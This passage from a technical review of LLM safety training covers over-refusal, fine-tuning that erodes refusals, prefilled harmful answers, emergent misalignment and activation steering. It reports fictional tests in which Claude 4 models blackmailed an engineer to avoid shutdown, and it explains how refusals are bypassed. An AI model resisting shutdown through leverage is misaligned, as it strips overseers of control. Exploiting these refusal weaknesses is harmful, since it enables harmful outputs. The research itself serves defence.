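where p(w) is the probability of token w as the first token of the answer. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. On both harmful and harmless-but-alarming prompts, it was lower in the model trained with refusal sentences, which therefore committed itself sooner to one kind of answer.

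They also blanked out the prompt's tokens one at a time to see which token affected the entropy most, and sorted the results by hand. In the Llama model trained on both parts, a risky word had the most effect in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, and a word with little meaning did in another 24. In the model trained on explanations, more informative parts of the request had the most effect in 78 of the 79. The sorting involves judgement and the entropy of one token is a narrow measure, but the difference between the models is very large.

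In another experiment, Kim and Kim tried to create false refusals for chosen words. They trained five models on explanations, adding the refusal sentence only where the harmful request contained the word chosen for that model: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each model then complied less often with harmless requests containing its word. For "shoot", compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while the other four models stayed at 0.88 or above.

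The results for the other words are less clear. With 50 test prompts per word, the fall for "kill" is only three prompts. Compliance with "money" prompts fell from 0.60 to 0.36 in the model trained on that word, but it also fell to 0.42 in the four models whose refusal sentences had nothing to do with money. This is decent evidence that a refusal sentence can become tied to a word, but the effect is smaller and noisier than the main result.

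Word associations learned from the safety prompts also can't fully explain false refusals. An and Kim found no significant difference in false refusals between models trained on refusals with prompts and those trained on refusals alone. The second group was fine-tuned without harmful prompts, so it couldn't have learned from them to refuse requests containing "kill". Part of the tendency to refuse such requests probably comes from pretraining, or from the alarming words in the refusals themselves.

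The most useful explanations were specific. When they named the requested action and its danger instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", the Llama model's compliance rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on XSTest and from 0.02 to 0.05 on MaliciousInstruct. Explanations kept their advantage over refusal sentences with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters. They also had this advantage without any training, when Kim and Kim changed the sample answers in a URIAL-style prompt for base models.

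### Setting a limit for every example

Another way to reduce false refusals is to change the objective of the training. Ordinary SFT minimises an average loss, so a model can do very well on easy harmful prompts and still fail badly on a few hard ones. Adding more safety data or giving it more weight makes the model more cautious everywhere. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead set limits that apply to each prompt separately:

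minimise the average of KL(π ‖ π_ref) over ordinary requests,

subject to π(refusal | x) ≥ a for every harmful prompt x,

and π(refusal | x) ≤ b for every harmless prompt x.

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a helpful but unsafe model, and a and b are thresholds. The model should stay as close as possible to π_ref while giving refusals a high enough probability after every harmful prompt and a low enough probability after every harmless one. In practice, each training example has its own weight, which grows as long as the model violates that example's limit. Once the model satisfies the limit comfortably, the example stops making it more cautious.

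Hounie and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 1,000 long Alpaca answers and about 12,000 safety examples. The model refused 100% of harmful prompts that it had not seen in training, and its win rate on ordinary requests fell by 5%. With the alternatives that reached the same refusal rate, including one that limited only the average, the win rate fell by 9%. Among the 5% of test examples that broke the limits most, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the method that limited only the average.

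The method protects only the harmless prompts that a developer includes, which in this experiment were ordinary requests. The helpfulness test also used ordinary requests, so the 5% figure is little evidence of how the model handles prompts like those in XSTest. A natural next step would be to combine these limits with harmless prompts that sound alarming.

### Learning reasons as well as answers

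If explanations help a model recognise harmless requests, they might also help it recognise harmful ones unlike those in its training data, and Kim and Kim's experiment gives some direct evidence of this. On four sets of tests that include jailbreaks, the Llama model trained only on refusal sentences complied with 25% of harmful requests, while the one trained only on explanations complied with 20%. For Mistral, the figures were 27% and 15%. Models trained on both refusals and explanations did about as well as those trained only on explanations, so the benefit came from adding explanations, not from removing refusals.

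A model can also be trained to reason about a request before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this form of safety training in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They gave a model written safety rules, had it reason about how the rules applied to a request, and used the reasoning for fine-tuning. This is meant to teach the model how to apply a rule, whereas ordinary safety SFT shows it only the resulting answer.

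Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, built on this method by having a model produce and correct its own reasoning:

1. The model receives a request, a set of rules, and sometimes the beginning of a flawed line of reasoning that could lead to a harmful answer. It has to continue from there.
2. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be wrong.
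3. A separate classifier keeps the cases in which the model refused a harmful request or complied with a harmless one.
4. SFT trains the original model on this reasoning and the answers, without loss on the flawed beginnings. The fine-tuned model then produces the data for the next round.

The team used 5,000 safety prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones, and trained two 14-billion-parameter models that already reasoned before answering. The table gives the average share of safe responses on six sets of jailbreaks after two rounds, with no rules in the prompt unless stated.

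| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Original model with the rules in its prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Reasoning removed (ZeroThink) | 58.9% | 25.0% |
| SFT on answers produced with the rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 95.8% |

Every method in the table responded safely to at least 98% of direct harmful requests, and only the unchanged model scored lower. The methods differed more when a jailbreak disguised the request. One jailbreak, CodeChameleon, hides the request in encrypted text inside a programming task. ZeroThink responded safely to 11–14% of these prompts, SFT with the rules to 61–66%, and STAR-S to 90–95%.

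This doesn't prove that training on reasons generalises better than training on answers, because ZeroThink also stops the model from reasoning when it answers, so the model has no chance to work out what an encrypted request means. A better comparison would train a model on safe answers alone and still let it reason after training. STAR-S also differs from the simpler SFT method in several ways, including the flawed beginnings, the hints and the second round. Safety fell when Wu and colleagues removed the hints or the flawed beginnings, so the kind of reasoning mattered.

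Agent-SafetyBench, which tests models that use software tools, gives better evidence of generalisation. The STAR-S training contained only single exchanges with a user, yet it raised Qwen3-14B's safety score on this benchmark from 41.6% to 71.0%, and from 34.9% to 65.1% on the tasks in which the model had to act in a simulated environment. The team didn't try answer-only training on this test either.

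Reasoning about rules does not by itself prevent false refusals. The STAR-S models refused 11.6% and 14.1% of the prompts in two harmless sets, including XSTest. Leaving out the general rules about being helpful raised the rates to 15.9% and 18.7% and hardly changed safety. Presumably, a model that reasons only about what could go wrong will find a reason to refuse more often.

### Training Claude on principles

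Anthropic has tested whether giving reasons helps one of its own models in situations where the model acts for itself instead of advising a user. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model with a goal and access to tools sometimes acted very unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

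They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Then they produced better answers by adding instructions to the system prompt and removing them before training, as in context distillation. These answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave them advice. This dataset contained no scenarios similar to the tests. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

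| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on 10,000 demonstrations of the right behaviour, in situations much like the test, had only a small effect, while demonstrations that also showed the reasons for the behaviour had a large effect. The advice dataset matched the best of these with 1/28 as much text, and led to the least misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Developers have more reason to trust the advice dataset's results because its examples don't resemble the test, so the model can't simply have learned how to pass it.

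The comparison is less clean than Kim and Kim's, because the better answers may have differed in more than their reasons. For the advice data, Claude wrote a first answer to each dilemma, then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the unrevised answers hardly helped, with a misbehaviour rate of 19%, even though they were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably also gave reasons. The quality of the reasons seems to matter as much as their presence.

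These reasons were in the text the user sees. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's extended thinking for these datasets, so the results don't depend on the long private reasoning used in STAR-S.

The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then ran SFT on ordinary chats. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The documents contained no demonstrations to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues think the documents changed how the model expects an AI to behave, an expectation it had learned partly from science fiction. One test supports this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

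Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information. The researchers suggest that a chat containing facts the model doesn't know may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Ordinary SFT has the same problem with unfamiliar facts. Demonstrations may therefore be a poor way to teach a model new principles, even if they work well for teaching it to apply those it has already learned.

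Training a model on good behaviour sometimes improves its behaviour only in situations like those in its training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios like those in their tests, scores improved on those tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

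Anthropic has used methods that teach principles since Opus 4.5, but it also changed other parts of its training, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. Training on good reasons is probably better than training on good answers alone. A developer still has to test the model in situations that look nothing like the training data, because both narrow and broad learning would produce a low rate of misbehaviour on familiar tests.

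## Why later fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour

A company that builds on a chat model often fine-tunes it further, for example to summarise its documents or to answer in its house style. Afterwards, the model often stops refusing some requests that it refused before, which the company may not expect. The new training changes the same weights that produce the refusals, and the SFT loss favours refusals only if the training data contains them. Deliberately harmful data weakens refusals most, but ordinary data can also weaken them considerably.

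### Ordinary data, fewer refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular instruction datasets. They made one pass over each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. One dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions and answers about images, so they attached an image encoder to the Llama model for it. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning.

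| Training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before | Llama 2-Chat 7B, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | not tested | not tested |

Each dataset had its own system prompt, which is why the starting rates differ. For each dataset, the team used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but more passes over the data did not always. Both models lost more safety in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well.

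The effect also occurs in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 examples. In seven of the models, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs. Fine-tuning on Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and on Code-Alpaca, a coding dataset, in 15 of 21. The median increases were 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca.

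Training on a narrow task usually did little harm. Compliance mostly changed by no more than a few points after training on GSM8K maths problems or medical exam questions. OLMo 2 13B was an exception, with compliance rising by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA in the two models tested with both methods.

Runs that differed only in their random seed also differed in harmful compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a developer has to test each fine-tuned model separately. The study tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its conclusions about behaviour don't cover models that reason before they answer.

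### The model still recognises harm

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. If a model had forgotten which requests are harmful, its activations should no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. They fitted the probes on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

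They read the activations at the two positions where Zhao, Huang and their colleagues had found signals of harmfulness and refusal: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template. For each position, they measured the separation

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless ones) / pooled standard deviation.

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38%, while the others kept 87%. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (a rank correlation of −0.87). The harmful requests that a model complied with had also moved furthest towards the harmless side.

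This is strong evidence that fine-tuning did not simply erase what these models had learned about harm. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Some of the change before the answer is also unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length lost separation there too. The probes also did less well on requests from new sources, where the models whose refusals had weakened kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

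*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It places the problem in the late feed-forward layers, where the network turns its representation of a request into either a refusal or a compliant answer. Its results count against an earlier explanation, that the damage comes from a small number of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Training on the examples with the lowest gradient scores weakened safety about as much as training on those with the highest scores or on a random mix.

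### Safety a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusals are easy to disturb because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the model start one.

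To see where the chat model and the base model differ, the team took a harmful answer y to each instruction x and computed the KL divergence at every position k:

Dₖ = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)).

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence is high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. For illustration, suppose the chat model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and the base model with 0.05. If refusing and not refusing are the only two outcomes, the divergence is about 2.65. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might switch to a refusal with probability 0.10 and the base model with 0.05. The divergence is then only about 0.02, and the chat model will probably finish the harmful answer.

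A small change at the start can be enough because the probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

If a model is very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, the whole answer is very unlikely, even if training hasn't changed how likely the model is to continue one it has begun. Standard training does little to change that second probability. People who write demonstrations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that nearly always starts with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal produce only small gradient updates, because the base model already assigns them a high probability once the refusal has begun.

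If this account is right, a chat model should often continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals by changing how the model begins its answers. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with set phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many task datasets lack these openings. The first tokens therefore have unusually large losses and gradients, and the resulting updates may also disturb the openings of refusals. Qi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but it is consistent with their finding that most of the increase in harmful answers came early in fine-tuning. Ten updates on a dataset for turning questions into database queries raised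 Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 13.6%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 14.9%. With dialogue summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a more general theory. Even if the first updates for a new task point away from the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can bend later updates towards them. In this theory, the damage early on grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so it should start slowly. But most of the damage to Llama 2-Chat came within ten updates. The theory may still describe those first few updates, or slower damage in other models.

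### Two ways to protect the opening

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. The first trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, they gave the model the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. The training also included ordinary Alpaca requests with Llama 2-Chat's own answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

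After this training, the model gave harmful answers in only 2.8% of cases when the researchers supplied five harmful tokens, and in 4.5% when they supplied 40. Its win rate on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also lost less safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data.

The second remedy changes the loss used in later fine-tuning. It multiplies the gradient for each answer token by a weight,

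wₜ = 2σ(βₜ [log π_chat(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)]),

where π_chat is the original chat model, π is the model in training, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes a token likelier than the original did. With βₜ = 2, it falls to 0.24 by the time the token has become 2.7 times as likely. With βₜ = 0.1, it is still 0.95. The team used large values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

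The table shows results for Llama 2-Chat 7B, which gave harmful answers in 1.5% of cases before further fine-tuning. The task scores measure overlap with reference answers for the first two tasks and accuracy for the third.

| New task | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, constrained SFT | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
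| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The method clearly worked, but it is less clear that protecting the first tokens was the reason. When the team used the weak setting of 0.1 for every token, harmful answers rose only to 3.9% and 3.3% on the first two tasks, and the task scores matched those of ordinary SFT. With harmless data, any mild restraint on the updates may therefore provide most of the benefit. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, though Qi and colleagues report that this accounts for only part of the benefit. Gemma 1.1 7B, which they trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, lost almost no safety even with ordinary SFT.

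A model that starts by refusing is not necessarily safe. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding models whose safety had been damaged by further training, and found that they often began with a strong preference for refusing but still went on to write harmful content. Safety training can also affect more than the start of an answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that trains the model's reasoning and keeps its divergence from the base model high throughout answers to safety prompts. This divergence measures how much the model has changed, but doesn't show whether the change made it safer.

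### The template used in training

The chat template affects how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that deliberately using different templates in training and in use can preserve safety, while keeping the same template, as is usually advised, leads to the most harmful behaviour.

They trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on GSM8K with several templates and tested each resulting model with every template. One template added Meta's safety prompt, and another put safety reminders before and after the user's message. The table gives accuracy on the maths problems and the share of harmful answers to 400 harmful requests, which they chose from categories where fine-tuned models do badly.

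| Template in training | Template in use | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Plain | Safety reminders | 31.3% | 0.2% |

Training with the safety prompt weakened safety more than training without it. One likely reason is that the model learned to solve maths problems when it saw the prompt, which weakened the prompt's connection with refusing. Adding the prompt only after training leaves that connection mostly intact. In this experiment, doing so lowered maths accuracy by about two or three points compared with training and testing on the plain template.

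Adding refusals to the training set nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests similar in style to the added examples. But the fine-tuned model still often complied with harmful requests combined with maths problems. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it only afterwards reduced such compliance considerably.

### The style of the requests

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to associate a certain kind of wording with a helpful answer. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, first looked for signs of this in 36 existing chat models. They removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests, leaving only the harmful topic. Thirty-two of the models gave harmful answers more often to the full requests than to the shortened ones. However, the phrases may have mattered partly because they turned a bare topic into a clear request.

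Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000 harmless requests, including one in which every request asked for a list and another in which every request asked for a poem. Harmful answers increased with every training set, but the increase was sharpest when the harmful requests asked for the same format as the training data. Mixing in requests without the phrase that asked for a format reduced the effect, and training on varied styles produced the smallest overall increase. It made little difference whether the phrase came at the beginning or the end of the request.

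This resembles the way a stock refusal can become tied to words such as "kill", except that here the wording leads the model to comply. It also helps explain why fine-tuning on instruction datasets weakened safety more than fine-tuning on maths problems in experiments by Cao and colleagues, because harmful requests look much more like general instructions than like maths problems.

### Narrow training, broad changes

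In the cases so far, users had to ask for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody asks it to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on code with security vulnerabilities, and the models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

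Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn from what an answer implies about the assistant giving it. Insecure code implies a badly behaved assistant when it is slipped into a user's program, but a helpful one when it teaches a student about vulnerabilities.

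Several later studies support an explanation based on character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation would be.

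Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after such training. Features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, while features linked to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Web documents that activated the harmful features often described villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on requests and answers made from the same content did. So it may matter that the model learns to give the bad answers as the assistant.

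Training a model to write bad code can also change its other behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal by Soligo and colleagues that this broad change is easier to learn than a change limited to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the result is surprising. It investigates whether the base model already represents the training data and the bad behaviour in similar ways, even though they look unrelated to people.

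A developer could cause this problem by accident. *Knowingly Wrong* builds on an earlier finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions also makes a model more likely to behave maliciously. It also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after later training on harmless data, general tests no longer revealed the misalignment, but the model still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data. Developers therefore need to test a fine-tuned model in the formats it was trained on as well as with standard questions.

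### Protecting the data, the loss or the weights

To keep a model safe during fine-tuning, a developer can add safety examples to the data, change the loss, or restrict which weights change. Xiao and colleagues compared methods of each kind, along with the template method, on three models. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on Dolly. Each cell lists the change in the rate of harmful answers, then the change in the win rate on ordinary requests, both in percentage points.

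| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +29.5 / +6.5 | +41.6 / +4.7 | +33.8 / +1.7 |
| Data: ordinary safety examples | −1.0 / +6.1 | −3.7 / +5.3 | −5.2 / +2.1 |
| Data: safety examples in matching styles | −1.9 / +5.9 | −4.5 / +5.9 | −5.8 / +1.9 |
| Loss: constrained first tokens | 0.0 / +7.7 | −2.2 / +6.7 | +0.5 / +2.1 |
| Weights: frozen safety layers | +25.2 / +5.9 | +29.6 / +6.8 | +34.3 / +1.6 |
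| Template: safety prompt only in use | +37.6 / +6.3 | +11.2 / +4.5 | −1.4 / +1.6 |

Safety examples and the constrained loss prevented nearly all the damage with little or no loss of helpfulness. The template method worked for Gemma, helped Llama somewhat and failed for Qwen, so the good results with Llama 2-Chat don't hold for every newer model.

The differences between methods were larger when the training data had a single style. After training on requests for poems, Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers to requests for poems rose by 39.4 points without a defence and by 16.6 points with ordinary safety examples. With 50 safety examples that also asked for poems, the rate fell by 1.5 points. The matching examples hardly affected what the model learned about writing poems.

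The constrained loss also held up well in these tests, but it could slow the learning of a new style. When Qwen2.5 learned to write legal documents, ordinary training raised its win rate by 29.1 points and constrained training by only 11.5. This is expected because a model that has to keep its old openings will be slower to learn a style that begins differently.

Safety examples have not always worked this well. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca mixed with refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Adding 500 refusals lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better. The two studies used different models and settings, so it isn't clear why 1,000 examples were too few here when 50 were enough in the other study.

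Freezing layers did little here, perhaps because the remaining layers can still change how the model responds to a signal of harm. In the study of persona directions, removing those directions from the weight updates also had almost no effect, although removing them from the activations worked. Neither result rules out other ways of protecting the weights, such as correcting an update with the difference between a base model and its chat version.

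Tian and colleagues combined two terms in the loss. One keeps the probabilities for the first answer token close to those of the original model, and the other trains the model on complete refusals to eight trusted prompts. Using both worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. The models refused only 2.73% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average. They designed the method to protect against harmful training data, so its drawbacks in ordinary fine-tuning are less certain.

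### Learning from the model's own answers

If unfamiliar openings cause much of the damage, a model should lose less of its safety behaviour when it learns from answers it wrote itself. Self-distillation reduced the forgetting of facts in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. For safety, most of the evidence is about the reverse problem, in which safety training damages other abilities.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model wrote its own answers during safety training, and a frozen copy of the model, with extra safety guidance in its prompt, supplied a target for every token. With the same amount of data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than learning from another model's answers. It also beat training on a fixed set of the model's own earlier answers, so the benefit came from using answers generated by the current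 version of the model. The advantage was largest in small models, reaching 8.85 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with only 100 harmful prompts. It created the teacher by adding a refusal direction to the model's activations. The average rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average score on five tests of ability stayed about the same (68.9 before, 69.2 after). For Llama 3 8B, harmful answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The method also limits its training loss to 50 tokens associated with refusal, which may be as good an explanation for why ability barely changed as the use of the model's own answers.

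*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that when this kind of training is used for safety, the model's answers can become less expressive as they become safer. Its solution begins with SFT.

It is reasonable to expect that fine-tuning a model on its own answers would preserve more of its safety behaviour than fine-tuning it on answers from another source, but the evidence is indirect. None of these studies fine-tuned a safe chat model on the same ordinary task with each kind of answer and then compared how often the resulting models gave harmful answers.

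## How Llama 2 models have served safety research

Several studies have used Llama 2-Chat to test how fine-tuning weakens refusals. Researchers have also used the Llama 2 models to steer behaviour from inside the network, build a safety classifier, transfer refusals from one model to another, and study safety training that starts from an instruction-tuned model. These projects differ in how much they show about SFT, because some start from the base model and others from a chat model that had already been through RLHF.

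### Why researchers chose these models

Researchers can download both the Llama 2 base model and the chat model that Meta built from it. They can then examine either model's internals, train it further, or subtract one model's weights from the other's, none of which a company's chat service allows. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that Llama 2-Chat was one of the publicly available models trained with RLHF, while InstructGPT and GPT-4 were proprietary. Llama 2's less restrictive licence also helped. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 but had limited the original LLaMA to non-commercial use.

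The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it can run on a single GPU. Training takes more memory, but Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) write in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that one machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs is enough for RLHF at this size. The larger versions let researchers check whether a result holds as models grow. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies one steering method to the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

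Llama 2-Chat's strong refusals also make damage to its safety alignment easy to see. In *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the smallest version answered only 3% of harmful instructions without a refusal phrase, but 96% after it was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Because Meta had described the training in detail, researchers knew roughly which stages had produced the refusals, even though they couldn't see the data.

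### Steering the chat model

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested a way to strengthen or weaken a behaviour without changing any weights. (The study is often cited under the first author's former name, Rimsky.) Turner and colleagues had earlier used the difference in activations between just two prompts, and had tried this only on GPT-2-XL, an older base model. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs. They chose Llama 2-Chat to find out whether steering still works after RLHF.

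Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. In one pair for refusal, the question is how to plagiarise an essay without detection. One answer gives a tip and the other declines. The steering vector for layer L is the average difference between the activations at the two letters,

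v_L = (1/N) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)],

where N is the number of pairs, p is the question, c₊ is the letter for the behaviour and c₋ is the other letter. The question is identical in both versions, so most of what the activations contain about its topic cancels out. When the model writes an answer, the software adds a multiple of v_L to the activations at every position after the prompt.

The team made vectors for seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 pairs for each, and tested them on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. For corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For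 five of the seven behaviours, adding the vector also strengthened the effect of a system prompt that asked for the same behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues then compared steering to SFT on the same questions. GPT-4 scored the 7-billion-parameter model's open-ended answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unchanged | Vector added | SFT | SFT and vector added |
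| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siding with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

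(The researchers' own name for the shutdown behaviour is "survival instinct", but in their scoring a high number means that the model accepts being switched off.)

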